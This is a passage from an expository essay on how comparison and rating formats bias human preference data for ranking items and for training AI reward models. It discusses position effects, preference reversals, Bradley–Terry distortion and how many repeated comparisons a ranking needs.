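*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset for training reward models, provides the best evidence on whether position affects one format more than the other. Annotators rated two answers from language models, including a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, then said which answer they preferred and by how much. The second answer won the direct comparison in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Helpfulness scores showed a similar gap, with the second answer higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%.

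The second answer's lead was therefore about five percentage points in both formats. This suggests that neither format is much more sensitive to position than the other, but the test is weak. Annotators had just rated the answers when they compared them, so any effect of position on the ratings could carry over to the choice. Wang and colleagues also say that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which would explain some or all of the lead.

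Leaving out undecided cases, the second answer won 53% of the comparisons. If that lead was entirely due to position, a researcher who always showed a new system's answer second would conclude that the new system was slightly better than an old one of equal quality. Position also affected Carterette and colleagues' assessors, whose agreement on "definite" preferences depended on which side the preferred page was on.

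In the audio–text experiment, people scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, with no significant difference between readers and listeners. Broukhim and colleagues recommend ratings for audio partly because they think a researcher can't correct a simple choice for order afterwards. That is true of a single choice, but if she varies the order across many choices, she can add a term for the second position to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate it from all the pairs at once.

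The left-to-right order of a rating scale can also affect the answers. Cena and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which students agreed more with statements about their college when "strongly agree" was on the left of the scale instead of the right. Yan and Keusch (2015) reversed an 11-point scale and found that average ratings moved towards whichever end was on the left.

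Such a shift does little harm to a ranking if everyone sees the scale in the same direction, because it affects all the items. In a comparison, a preference for the left side of the screen helps one item at the other's expense, so a fixed layout is riskier for comparisons than for ratings, although it is easy to correct.

### One at a time or together

Comparisons seem most useful when people can see both items at once, but a small screen or a long text may make this impossible. *Choosing one at a time?* (Basu and Savani, 2017) compared showing people options one at a time with showing them all together. People were more likely to choose options that dominated others, meaning they were at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, when they saw all the options together. This was true whether or not the dominance was obvious.

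The researchers' explanation is that people think more deeply about options they see together. *Choosing one at a time?* also reports that people with a larger working memory span made better choices when options appeared together, and that an added processing load removed the benefit of seeing them together. A later review, *Choosing among options presented sequentially versus simultaneously* (Basu and Savani, 2019), concludes that people focus on the differences between options they see together, but judge each option more as a whole when they see them one by one.

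*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports a similar result in two monkeys choosing between amounts of two juices. Within each session, the same offers sometimes appeared together and sometimes in sequence. The monkeys chose less accurately, and with biases, when the offers came in sequence. Using the same offers both ways isolates the effect of presentation, although two monkeys choosing juice are only loosely comparable to people choosing novels.

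These results suggest that a phone showing one text at a time removes much of what makes comparisons accurate. Direct ratings should suffer less, because raters see only one text at a time anyway. But this is a prediction, since none of these experiments varied screen size or compared how much accuracy the two formats lose.

The evidence on time pressure is just as indirect. An added mental load isn't the same as a deadline, and nobody varied how much time the Norwegian law examiners had when their comparisons favoured readable papers over deeper ones. People in a hurry probably still notice style and length but miss a flaw on the third page, which would bias the answers in either format. Collecting more answers wouldn't correct this bias, as it would correct the errors if a deadline reduced attention evenly. With the same time limit, comparisons of two long texts are probably distorted more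 than ratings, because the person has twice as much to read.

Das's argument in favour of a sequence may seem to contradict Basu and Savani, but the two sequences are different. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, has a shopper compare two products together, then compare the winner with a third. Suppose she picks the best of two products with probability q and the best of three with probability r. Das shows that the sequence is better if

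q² > r.

If q is 0.95 and r is 0.70, the sequence finds the best product about 90% of the time, compared with 70% when the shopper looks at all three at once. If q is only 0.8, the sequence finds it 64% of the time, so the shopper does better looking at all three at once.

The formula slightly underestimates how often the sequence finds the best product, because that product has to win only one comparison if it arrives last. If the best product is equally likely to arrive in any position, the chance is q/3 + 2q²/3, or 69% when q is 0.8. Das's argument is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much less accurate people are with three products than with two. It also concerns finding the best product, not ranking them all.

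Interface effects have received little attention in AI training. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) calls the design of interfaces for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the interface and the training people received could alter which of two sequences of actions they said they preferred, even though the underlying reward stayed the same.

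### Ratings given without much thought

Survey researchers call it "satisficing" when someone gives an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. On a page of rating scales, one easy way to satisfice is straight-lining, or giving every item the same score.

A related problem appeared in a follow-up to the audio–text experiment, in which a small group heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. The reliability of a single person's scores was 0.03, compared with 0.31 for listeners in the main experiment. Broukhim and colleagues traced this to some raters who barely distinguished between the answers.

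A straight-liner who rates every item doesn't change the order, because she adds the same amount to each total. If two of ten raters do this, the gaps between the items' average scores shrink by a fifth. A straight-liner who rates only some of the items can change the order. Suppose two items both deserve a 3 and have ten ratings each. If two people who give everything a 5 rate only the first item, its average rises to 3.4. Assigning items to raters at random turns this error into noise, which more raters will reduce.

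The equivalent of straight-lining in a comparison is always clicking on the same side. If the researcher varies which side each item appears on, two such people among ten lower an 80% win rate to 74%, which is again an even loss. People who always click left are as easy to detect as straight-liners, but random answers are harder to detect in both formats. None of these studies counted careless answers in both formats with the same items, so it is unclear which format produces more of them.

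A slider adds another source of bias if its handle has a starting position. Suppose a hurried rater moves it only part of the way to the score she would give after careful thought:

reported score = start + attention × (considered score − start).

As an illustration, suppose the slider starts at 50. A long essay deserves 80 but gets attention of 0.2, so its score is 56. A short essay deserves 60 and gets attention of 0.8, so its score is 58. As with novels A and B, the order is wrong even though the rater made no random errors. If attention were 0.2 for both, the scores would be 56 and 52, and the order would be right. To measure the effect, a researcher could randomise the starting position and check whether the scores shift with it. Hiding the numbers, as Broukhim and colleagues did, doesn't prevent it.

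The middle of the scale can also attract answers. Cena and colleagues cite Garland (1991), who found that some people chose the midpoint to avoid giving a more negative answer. Weijters and colleagues (2010) found that a neutral midpoint led to fewer extreme answers and more agreement. The labels also matter, since average ratings were higher when the bottom of a scale had a label such as −4 instead of 1.

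If people are reluctant to criticise, weak items will bunch near the middle of the scale and be hard to rank. This affects ratings more than comparisons, because people can choose the better of two bad items without calling either one bad. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A coarse five-point scale may explain many of these ties, so they don't show how often reluctance was the cause.

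### How well the repairs work

The simplest way to correct for position bias in comparisons is to show each item equally often on each side. Suppose the better of two items should win 56.2% of the time, and being on the left adds 0.5 to an item's log odds. The better item then wins 67.9% of the time on the left and 43.8% on the right, for an average of 55.9%. A much stronger bias, which adds 3 to the log odds, reduces the average to 51.1%, and the researcher then needs between five and six times as many answers. When the effect is as small as the one in Wang and colleagues' data, she needs few extra answers.

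Another option is to ask for less on each screen. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) provides the closest evidence. People labelled the emotions in a text by choosing from a small set of labels, a large set, or a set the researchers had filtered in advance. Like the small set, the filtered set kept mental effort and time low, but it allowed more accurate descriptions. However, choosing a label isn't the same as stating a preference, and the study doesn't show that people rank items better when they judge fewer qualities at a time. Filtering is also risky because people can't choose a label the filter has removed.

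Attention checks remove some careless participants. Broukhim and colleagues paired a coherent answer with a nonsensical one and excluded the 12 participants, out of 106, who preferred the nonsense. Someone answering at random would pass this check about half the time. If all 12 were answering at random, about 12 others doing the same probably passed, making up about 13% of those who remained. Only about 3% of people answering at random would pass five such checks. But nonsense is easy to notice, so even someone who passes every check may miss a subtle error in a long answer.

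Researchers can also exclude people whose answers are inconsistent. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with human feedback data for AI systems in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors around a shared opinion would rarely move averages that far unless each prompt had few raters, and they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. But the change isn't necessarily an improvement. People may be inconsistent because they find a question hard, and excluding them can remove a point of view along with the errors.

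Working conditions may also change how a rater judges during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit data for this, but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Researchers can't rely on the usual tests of a reward model to reveal such problems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators didn't notice when experimenters had swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in standard measures of performance.

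Instead of excluding people, a researcher can estimate how reliable each one is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each worker a competence:

log odds that a worker prefers item i to item j = competence × (score of i − score of j).

A worker with zero competence answers at random, and one with negative competence tends to pick the worse item. The method estimates all the workers' competences and the items' scores together, so careful workers have more influence on the result.

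If half the workers have a competence of 1 and the other half answer at random, the careful workers pick the better of two items 1 unit apart 73% of the time, but all the workers together pick it only 62% of the time. A researcher who counts every answer equally needs to collect about 2.4 times as many answers to be as sure of the order as one who can identify and ignore the random workers. Shejole and colleagues report that their method is robust to both random and deliberately wrong answers in experiments with real and simulated data.

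The model still can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all the workers miss what makes novel A good, their agreement leads the model to rate them as competent and rank B first. A worker with unusual tastes, or the only one who read A to the end, may look unreliable. Ratings carry the same risk if a researcher gives more weight to people who agree with the average.

Correcting an uneven loss of attention therefore requires changing the task itself, such as by giving people more time or prompting them to look at the part they tend to miss. In the example of A and B, raising attention to A's advantage from 0.25 to just over 0.5 would restore the right order.

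## Whether the format changes the preference

Better layouts, attention checks and longer deadlines can recover a person's true order only if she has one before the researcher asks. Many psychologists think people often don't. They hold the constructive view, that people work out what they prefer while answering, so a different question can lead to a different preference. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) review research behind this view in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* and argue that interface designers should plan for it.

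If the constructive view is right, supporters of both formats have a problem. Suppose a reader always picks novel B over C but always scores C above B. Her answers contain no noise in either format, so asking her more often won't show which order is true. The psychologist Amos Tversky considered this dependence on the method of asking perhaps the main evidence for the constructive view.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

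The best-known example is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One was a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In the second experiment, people stated the most they would pay for each bet, and the third used real payoffs.

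| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price | Selling | Buying | Selling |
| Payoffs | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real |
| (a) Chose safe bet, priced it higher | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| (b) Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| (c) Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| (d) Chose long shot, priced it higher | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |

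Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. Choosing has no natural starting point, so the amount to win matters less. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. More people priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had almost no relation to how many people chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

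Noise can produce reversals and make one kind more common than the other. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the safe bet, and everyone errs 5% of the time when choosing and 30% of the time when pricing. Then people will choose the safe bet but price the risky one higher 23.5% of the time, and do the opposite only 8.5% of the time. So the lopsided results alone don't prove that the format changed anyone's preference.

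Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore tested a model of this kind. If p is the share of true preferences that favour the safe bet, and each format has its own error rate, the shares in the table should satisfy

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can't exceed 0.25, but the three experiments give about 0.29, 0.27 and 0.30. Sampling error might explain the small excess, so the researchers also checked what the model implies at the limit, where p is 0.5. Reversals b and c should then be equally common, but they clearly weren't in any of the three experiments. The students also rated how strong their preferences were, and those who reversed felt as strongly about their choices as those who didn't.

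One student's answers show how stable a reversal can be. He chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he compared them. When he priced each bet three times, he asked for 400 points every time for the safe bet, and 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot.

The classic preference reversal is between choices and prices, and prices also differ from ratings. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities, whereas prices depended mainly on the payoffs. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that attractiveness ratings and buying prices put gambles in different orders. The classic reversal is therefore good evidence that the question can change the preference, but weak evidence that people who rate novels from 1 to 5 will contradict their own choices.

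### The most important quality

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. It proposed that people give more weight to the most important quality when they choose than when they match. Psychologists call this the prominence effect.

Suppose a tenant cares most about quiet. Flat P is quieter and costs $1,050 a month, while flat Q costs $900. When asked what rent would make P exactly as good as Q, she says $1,000. P costs more than that, so her answer implies that she prefers Q. If she then chooses P over Q because P is quieter, the two formats have given opposite rankings.

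Direct ratings seem to fall between choice and matching. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), people favoured the option that was better on the most important quality more often in choices and judgements of preference strength than in matching and judgements of monetary value. Rating scales gave intermediate results. So choices and ratings will probably differ in the same direction as choices and matching, but by less.

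This would be a response bias in at least one of the formats, but it's not obvious which. Someone who chooses may fall back on the most important quality because that makes deciding easy, while someone who fills in a rent has to think in money and may give it too much weight.

### Seen together or apart

Asking people for a price differs from asking them to choose in the kind of answer they give and in whether they see the options together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, varied only whether people saw the options together. He asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary and to say how much they would pay.

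| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

*Read the Sequences*, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives these average prices. When each student saw only one dictionary, the difference in price between the two could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

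Hsee attributes the reversal to how easily people can judge each quality when they see only one option. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who see one dictionary judge it mainly by its cover. Those who see both can tell that 20,000 is better. According to the evaluability hypothesis, people who see options together give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, and less to those that are easy.

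If this explanation is right, giving people the missing knowledge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students who priced CD players. Player A had less distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and player B held more discs (20 against 5). Students priced A higher when they saw both players, but B higher when each student saw only one. When the description also gave the distortion range for most players (0.002% to 0.012%), students priced A higher in both formats. A later review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein applies the same explanation to many similar reversals.

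In direct rating, a rater who knows the range of quality in the set can judge one item nearly as if the others were on screen, so showing her a few reference examples may give her much of the benefit of a comparison. Experts who already know the range should need these examples less.

Seeing both options together corrects some clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set with 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. The separate judgements are hard to defend, since the buyer of the larger set could throw the broken pieces away.

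In other cases the right answer is less clear. Hsee describes an experiment by Bazerman and colleagues in which people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. Most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour when they compared it with $500 each, but rated the equal split higher when they saw the settlements one at a time. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives a similar example of two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, while the other would create 1,000 and has a clean record. People tend to favour the first candidate when they judge the two together, but the second when they judge them separately.

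A comparison can also mislead by drawing attention to differences that won't matter later. Someone who sees two televisions side by side may pay extra for a slightly brighter picture, although she would never notice the difference at home. Comparing options helps when it makes it easier to judge a quality that matters in use, such as the number of entries in a dictionary.

Hsee points out that companies can exploit this. A manufacturer whose product is better on a hard-to-judge quality should advertise it next to a rival's, and one whose product is better on an easy-to-judge quality should show it alone. A researcher's choice of interface can unintentionally bias a ranking in the same way.

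### Ratings and choices of AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two formats give conflicting judgements of a language model's answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two answers to the same instruction, with "equal" as an option. Thirteen people worked in each format. For each item, they combined three people's judgements, then checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the choices. They also ran the test with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, in place of people.

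| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that about 60% of verdicts were inconsistent between the two formats. In three quarters of the human conflicts, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which may only reflect a coarse scale. Opposite winners are more serious. They occurred in about a third of the cases where people picked a winner in both formats, compared with the half that random verdicts would have produced.

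Even these conflicts needn't mean that the format changed anyone's preference, because different people did the rating and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice matched the combined verdict of three others choosing between the same answers. They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring agreement between the formats the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. People using different formats therefore disagreed no more than people using the same one. The comparison isn't exact, because three people's combined verdict is less noisy than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect.

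Other details also suggest noise. The two answers in a pair tended to have closer ratings when the formats conflicted than when they agreed, as one would expect if people were struggling to separate similar answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, by contrast, reversed even strong preferences. The paper's explanations of the conflict are also inconsistent. According to its abstract, people gave denser answers higher ratings but favoured accuracy when choosing. In one of its examples, however, the people choosing favoured the denser answer and the raters penalised it.

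In a control experiment, annotators saw two answers together but scored each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. The verdicts from these scores conflicted with those from separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, almost the same rate as before. Both sets of verdicts came from ratings, so the difference between rating and choosing can't explain this conflict. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two answers together, much as Hsee's students did. But noise could also produce a figure near 58%, and having new people repeat the separate ratings would show how much of the conflict is noise.

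The format also affected which AI system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model.

| Method of selecting answers | Win rate when people chose | Gain over random when people chose | Gain over random when people rated |
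|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on choices | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices did clearly better than training on ratings when people chose between responses, but slightly worse when they rated them. With 553 instructions, the gap between two win rates has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the result from ratings is effectively a draw, and the change between formats could be partly chance. Still, a developer who evaluated only with choices would have drawn a different conclusion from one who used only ratings.

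### How to separate noise from reversal

A better test would ask the same people about the same pairs twice in each format. If the format doesn't change their preferences and errors are independent, the rates of agreement should satisfy

(2 × agreement between formats − 1)² = (2 × repeat agreement for choices − 1) × (2 × repeat agreement for ratings − 1).

Suppose people compare and rate the same items twice. They repeat their choices on 80% of pairs, and their ratings put 70% of pairs in the same order both times. If noise were the only source of disagreement, the two formats would agree on about 74% of pairs. If they actually agree on only 55%, the format has probably changed some preferences. This estimate ignores ties and assumes that all pairs are equally hard. It also fails if people remember their first answers.

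### Whether money and experience remove reversals

Defenders of stable preferences have replied that students have little reason to think hard about imaginary bets, and that reversals should shrink with real money or experience. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results give this some support. In their first experiment, students who had chosen a safe bet priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, compared with 56% in the third experiment, which used real payoffs. But the money may not have caused the drop. People in the third experiment also received long individual instructions and could reconsider their answers twice, and the rate was already down to 51% in the second experiment, which had no real payoffs.

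Experience with gambling doesn't remove the effect either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with customers of a Las Vegas casino, who also reversed their preferences. Experience may help more when reversals come from not knowing what a number means. For example, a music librarian would probably know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary without seeing another one.

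### People with several principles

Someone may also give conflicting answers because she holds several principles and considers each one binding. This is called internal pluralism, and it matters most when researchers ask people how an automated system should make decisions. Suppose a school asks a teacher which of two pupils should get a scholarship. She wants to reward the best work, but she also wants rural pupils to get a fair share of the scholarships overall. Neither choosing between two pupils nor rating each one separately lets her express the second principle, because what it implies depends on who gets the other scholarships.

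Even when both principles apply to a pair, they may favour different pupils equally strongly. If the teacher still has to pick one, she may use a habit or shortcut unrelated to either principle. An "I can't decide" button would avoid this distortion and also show that the two principles are almost balanced for that pair. Formal modelling suggests that allowing this answer can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences accurately.

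People also seem to dislike making trade-offs. Pommeranz and colleagues describe a study by Aloysius and colleagues in which people told a decision aid how important various qualities were to them. Those who had to compare the qualities in pairs felt more conflict and accepted the aid less readily than those who rated each quality separately. Their decisions weren't necessarily worse. The result may not carry over to ranking novels, because people were comparing qualities, not items.

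### What "accurate" can mean when the formats conflict

If choices and ratings reliably give different orders, a researcher needs some other standard to decide which is more accurate. The simplest is whether a person gives the same order when asked again. This test can identify a noisy format, but it can't show which of two stable formats is more accurate. The student who chose the safe bet three times and priced the long shot higher three times was consistent in both formats.

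Prediction is more useful if the researcher knows what decision people will face. A shop that will display both dictionaries should ask people to judge them together, while a shop that will stock only one should ask about each separately. People who use an AI system usually see one answer at a time, so separate ratings are closer to their situation. But an order that predicts behaviour may also reproduce people's mistakes. Separate ratings might correctly predict that users will be happy with an answer even though it contains an error they would have noticed if they had seen a better answer beside it.

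The third standard is whether people endorse an order after thinking about it, which comes closest to Harsanyi's idea of an informed preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 participants in their third experiment and pointed out their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Others heard how the experimenter could exploit them in a "money pump". For example, the experimenter sells the long shot to the student from earlier for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for 400. The student has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Three more changed their answers after hearing this argument, and two refused.

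These interviews show that many people regard their own reversals as mistakes. They are weaker evidence about which answers people would settle on without pressure, because the experimenter became more insistent whenever someone resisted. Checco and Demartini's workers faced no such pressure and preferred the ranking from their own comparisons, but that ranking had the advantage of being based on many more answers.

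Reflection doesn't always produce a single order either. One participant accepted that he used one way of thinking to choose bets and another to price them, and said, "I wouldn't change them." If someone still holds both orders after considering the conflict, the most accurate ranking orders two items only where their answers in both formats agree and leaves other pairs unranked.

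## What comparisons cannot reveal: strength and group averages

Suppose everyone has stable preferences, the format doesn't change them, and the researcher knows who prefers which item. She can still get a group's ranking wrong, because she doesn't know how strong each preference is.

### The majority prefers A, but B has the higher average

Say 70% of readers prefer novel A to novel B by 1 unit, and 30% prefer B to A by 3 units. A's average lead over B is

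0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2,

so B has the higher average utility. But the researcher's record shows only that 70% prefer A. It would look the same if the minority preferred B by just 0.1 units, and A would then have the higher average.

Noise in people's choices reveals a little about strength, but not enough here. Let one unit be a preference with log odds of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. Readers in the majority then pick A 73% of the time, and readers in the minority pick it 5% of the time. If each reader answers once, A's share of the comparisons is

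0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526,

or about 53%. The fitted model puts A ahead by 0.10 units. With 1,000 readers, A gets a majority about 95% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always does.

The shape of the logistic curve causes the error. A preference of 1 unit moves a reader's win rate 23 percentage points away from 50%, and a preference of 3 units moves it only 45 points, so the minority's preferences count about twice as much even though they are three times as strong. The curve is nearly straight for small differences, so noisier readers would give a better result. If readers' log odds were half as large, B would win 51% of comparisons. If readers never erred, A would win 70%.

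The novel with the higher average can lose most of the comparisons only if readers' preferences are lopsided. If their preferences formed a bell curve around the average, that novel would win more than half of the comparisons.

Direct ratings would put B first if readers' scores reflected these strengths. But a researcher who standardises each reader's scores to correct for scale use loses this information. Standardised scores for two novels are always 1 and −1, so the ratings become votes and A wins. With more novels the correction is less drastic, but it still treats a reader who cares a great deal about all of them like one who hardly cares.

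### When to use the average and when to use the majority

Supporters of average utility argue that a group decision should depend on how much each person stands to gain or lose. If 70% of a canteen's customers slightly prefer a sauce with nuts and the other 30% are allergic to it, few people would decide by majority vote. Harsanyi argued for average utility by asking what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the novel example, she would choose B. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as a minimal requirement for an AI system whose users have different preferences.

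Supporters of majority preference reply that nobody can check whether one person's unit equals another's. Counting each person once avoids this problem and gives people no reason to exaggerate, whereas a reader who knows that strength counts can claim to prefer B by 10 units. With three or more items, however, a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority, even if every member has a consistent order.

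Whether to use the majority preference or the group average depends partly on what the ranking is for. A bookseller who wants to know which of two novels more customers will pick needs the majority preference. A health service choosing between treatments needs the average, and can often measure the stakes in a common unit such as days of illness. If the researcher has no believable common unit, the majority preference is easier to defend.

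### One comparison per person

If average utility is the target, one comparison per person isn't always enough to find the best item, even with unlimited people. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by what they call distortion, which is the highest average utility of any item divided by the average utility of the item a method picks. They let each person value items between 0 and 1, and let β be the log odds of choosing an item worth 1 over an item worth 0. With many items, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

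(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

An example with ten novels and a β of 5 shows where the bound comes from. About 20% of readers value novel A at 1 and the others at 0. The rest value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for A cancels out the majority's slight preference for the other novels, so A wins half of its comparisons against each of them. Comparisons among the other novels also split evenly, so the researcher can only guess which novel is A, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and each of the others' is 0.08.

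Two comparisons per person could identify A. A reader who compares A with two other novels picks it both times or rejects it both times about 62% of the time, because the minority nearly always picks it. For any other novel, the figure is 50%.

But using this clue can mean overruling the majority. If the minority shrinks to 19% of readers, A narrowly loses to every other novel, but its average utility is still more than twice theirs. A is then a Condorcet loser, an item that loses to every other item, and most voting rules that people consider reasonable avoid picking one. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each person makes, the same bound applies to any rule that picks a Condorcet loser no more often than a random guess would.

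Some rules come closer to the bound than others. With a single Bradley–Terry model, which here ranks items by their share of wins (the Borda rule), the worst case is at least about twice the bound when people choose very consistently. The maximal lotteries rule meets the bound exactly. It picks an item at random, with probabilities set so that no other item would beat its picks more than half the time on average. This guarantee covers only the worst case, and the rule would still pick A in the example with two novels.

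If a researcher compares some pairs much more often than others, a Bradley–Terry ranking can even place one option above another that most readers prefer and that has a higher average utility. Suppose 97% of readers value three novels, X, Y and Z, at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. With a β of 5, X beats Z in 3.2% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 3.6%. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the model ranks Y above X. But readers pick X over Y 71% of the time, and X's average utility is about six times as high.

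If everyone could have Z, this wouldn't matter. Gölz and colleagues use a case like this to criticise AI training, which usually limits how far a model can move from its starting point and so may prevent it from giving the best response. They also warn that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a single Bradley–Terry fit, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Their results show how wrong such a ranking could be, but they don't measure its actual error.

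### Asking the same person again

The researcher can learn how strong a preference is by repeating the question. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats each person must answer for each task. The paper takes average utility as the target without claiming that it is the right target.

Suppose everyone in a second group prefers A by 0.10 units. With one answer per reader, A wins 52.6% of comparisons in both this group and the original 70/30 group above. If the researcher asks each reader twice, she can tell the groups apart, because about 70% of the original group give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of the second.

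Two answers per reader generally aren't enough to recover a group's average strength of preference. If p is a reader's chance of picking A, one answer per reader reveals the group's average of p, two also reveal the average of p², and so on. The strength of her preference is log(p / (1 − p)), which isn't a combination of finitely many of these powers. Aiyer and Shao use this to construct, for any fixed number of answers per reader, two groups whose answers look identical but whose average strengths favour different items.

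Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow with log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two items, and that this growth is sufficient. The growth is slow, since each tenfold reduction in the gap requires only a fixed number of extra repeats.

The obvious method needs far more repeats. It estimates each reader's strength of preference from how often she picked A, caps the estimate at the largest possible strength, and averages over readers. The cap can only pull extreme estimates towards zero, so the method underestimates the strongest preferences. The number of repeats therefore has to grow with 1/gap², so a gap ten times smaller can require a hundred times as many.

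One of their solutions replaces the usual estimate with

strength = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/l),

where w is the number of times the reader picked A and l the number of times she picked B. A reader who picks A ten times out of ten gets a strength of 2.9 instead of infinity. Applied to many readers in the 70/30 group, the formula gives these results on average:

| Answers per reader | Estimated lead of A over B |
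|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.01 |
| 8 | −0.01 |
| 16 | −0.11 |
| 32 | −0.17 |
| No limit | −0.20 |

The researcher needs eight answers per reader to put B first. Three would be enough in principle if she knew there were exactly two kinds of reader, but she rarely knows this.

Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that needs fewer answers. It stops questioning each person at random, so most people give only a few answers, and it gives extra weight to answers from longer runs. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, although some people still had to answer many times.

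All these methods assume that a person's repeated answers are independent. If readers remember their first answer and repeat it, every preference looks equally strong and A comes first again. Existing data also rarely contain repeated answers from the same person. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Repeated questions also measure the strength of a preference relative to the noise in the answers, as Thurstone's scale does, so careful readers will have more influence on the average than careless ones.

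### Trade-offs within one person's preferences

Comparisons that don't record the strength of preferences can favor the worse option even when only one person's preferences matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of a developer choosing between two language models. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two comparisons to one, even though the developer values avoiding the error at 100 and each stylistic improvement at 0.2.

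They prove that no method can always find the preferred model from comparisons alone. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take two models that differ on two questions, with each model better on one of them.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response to each question is better, but disagree about which question matters more. They prefer different models.
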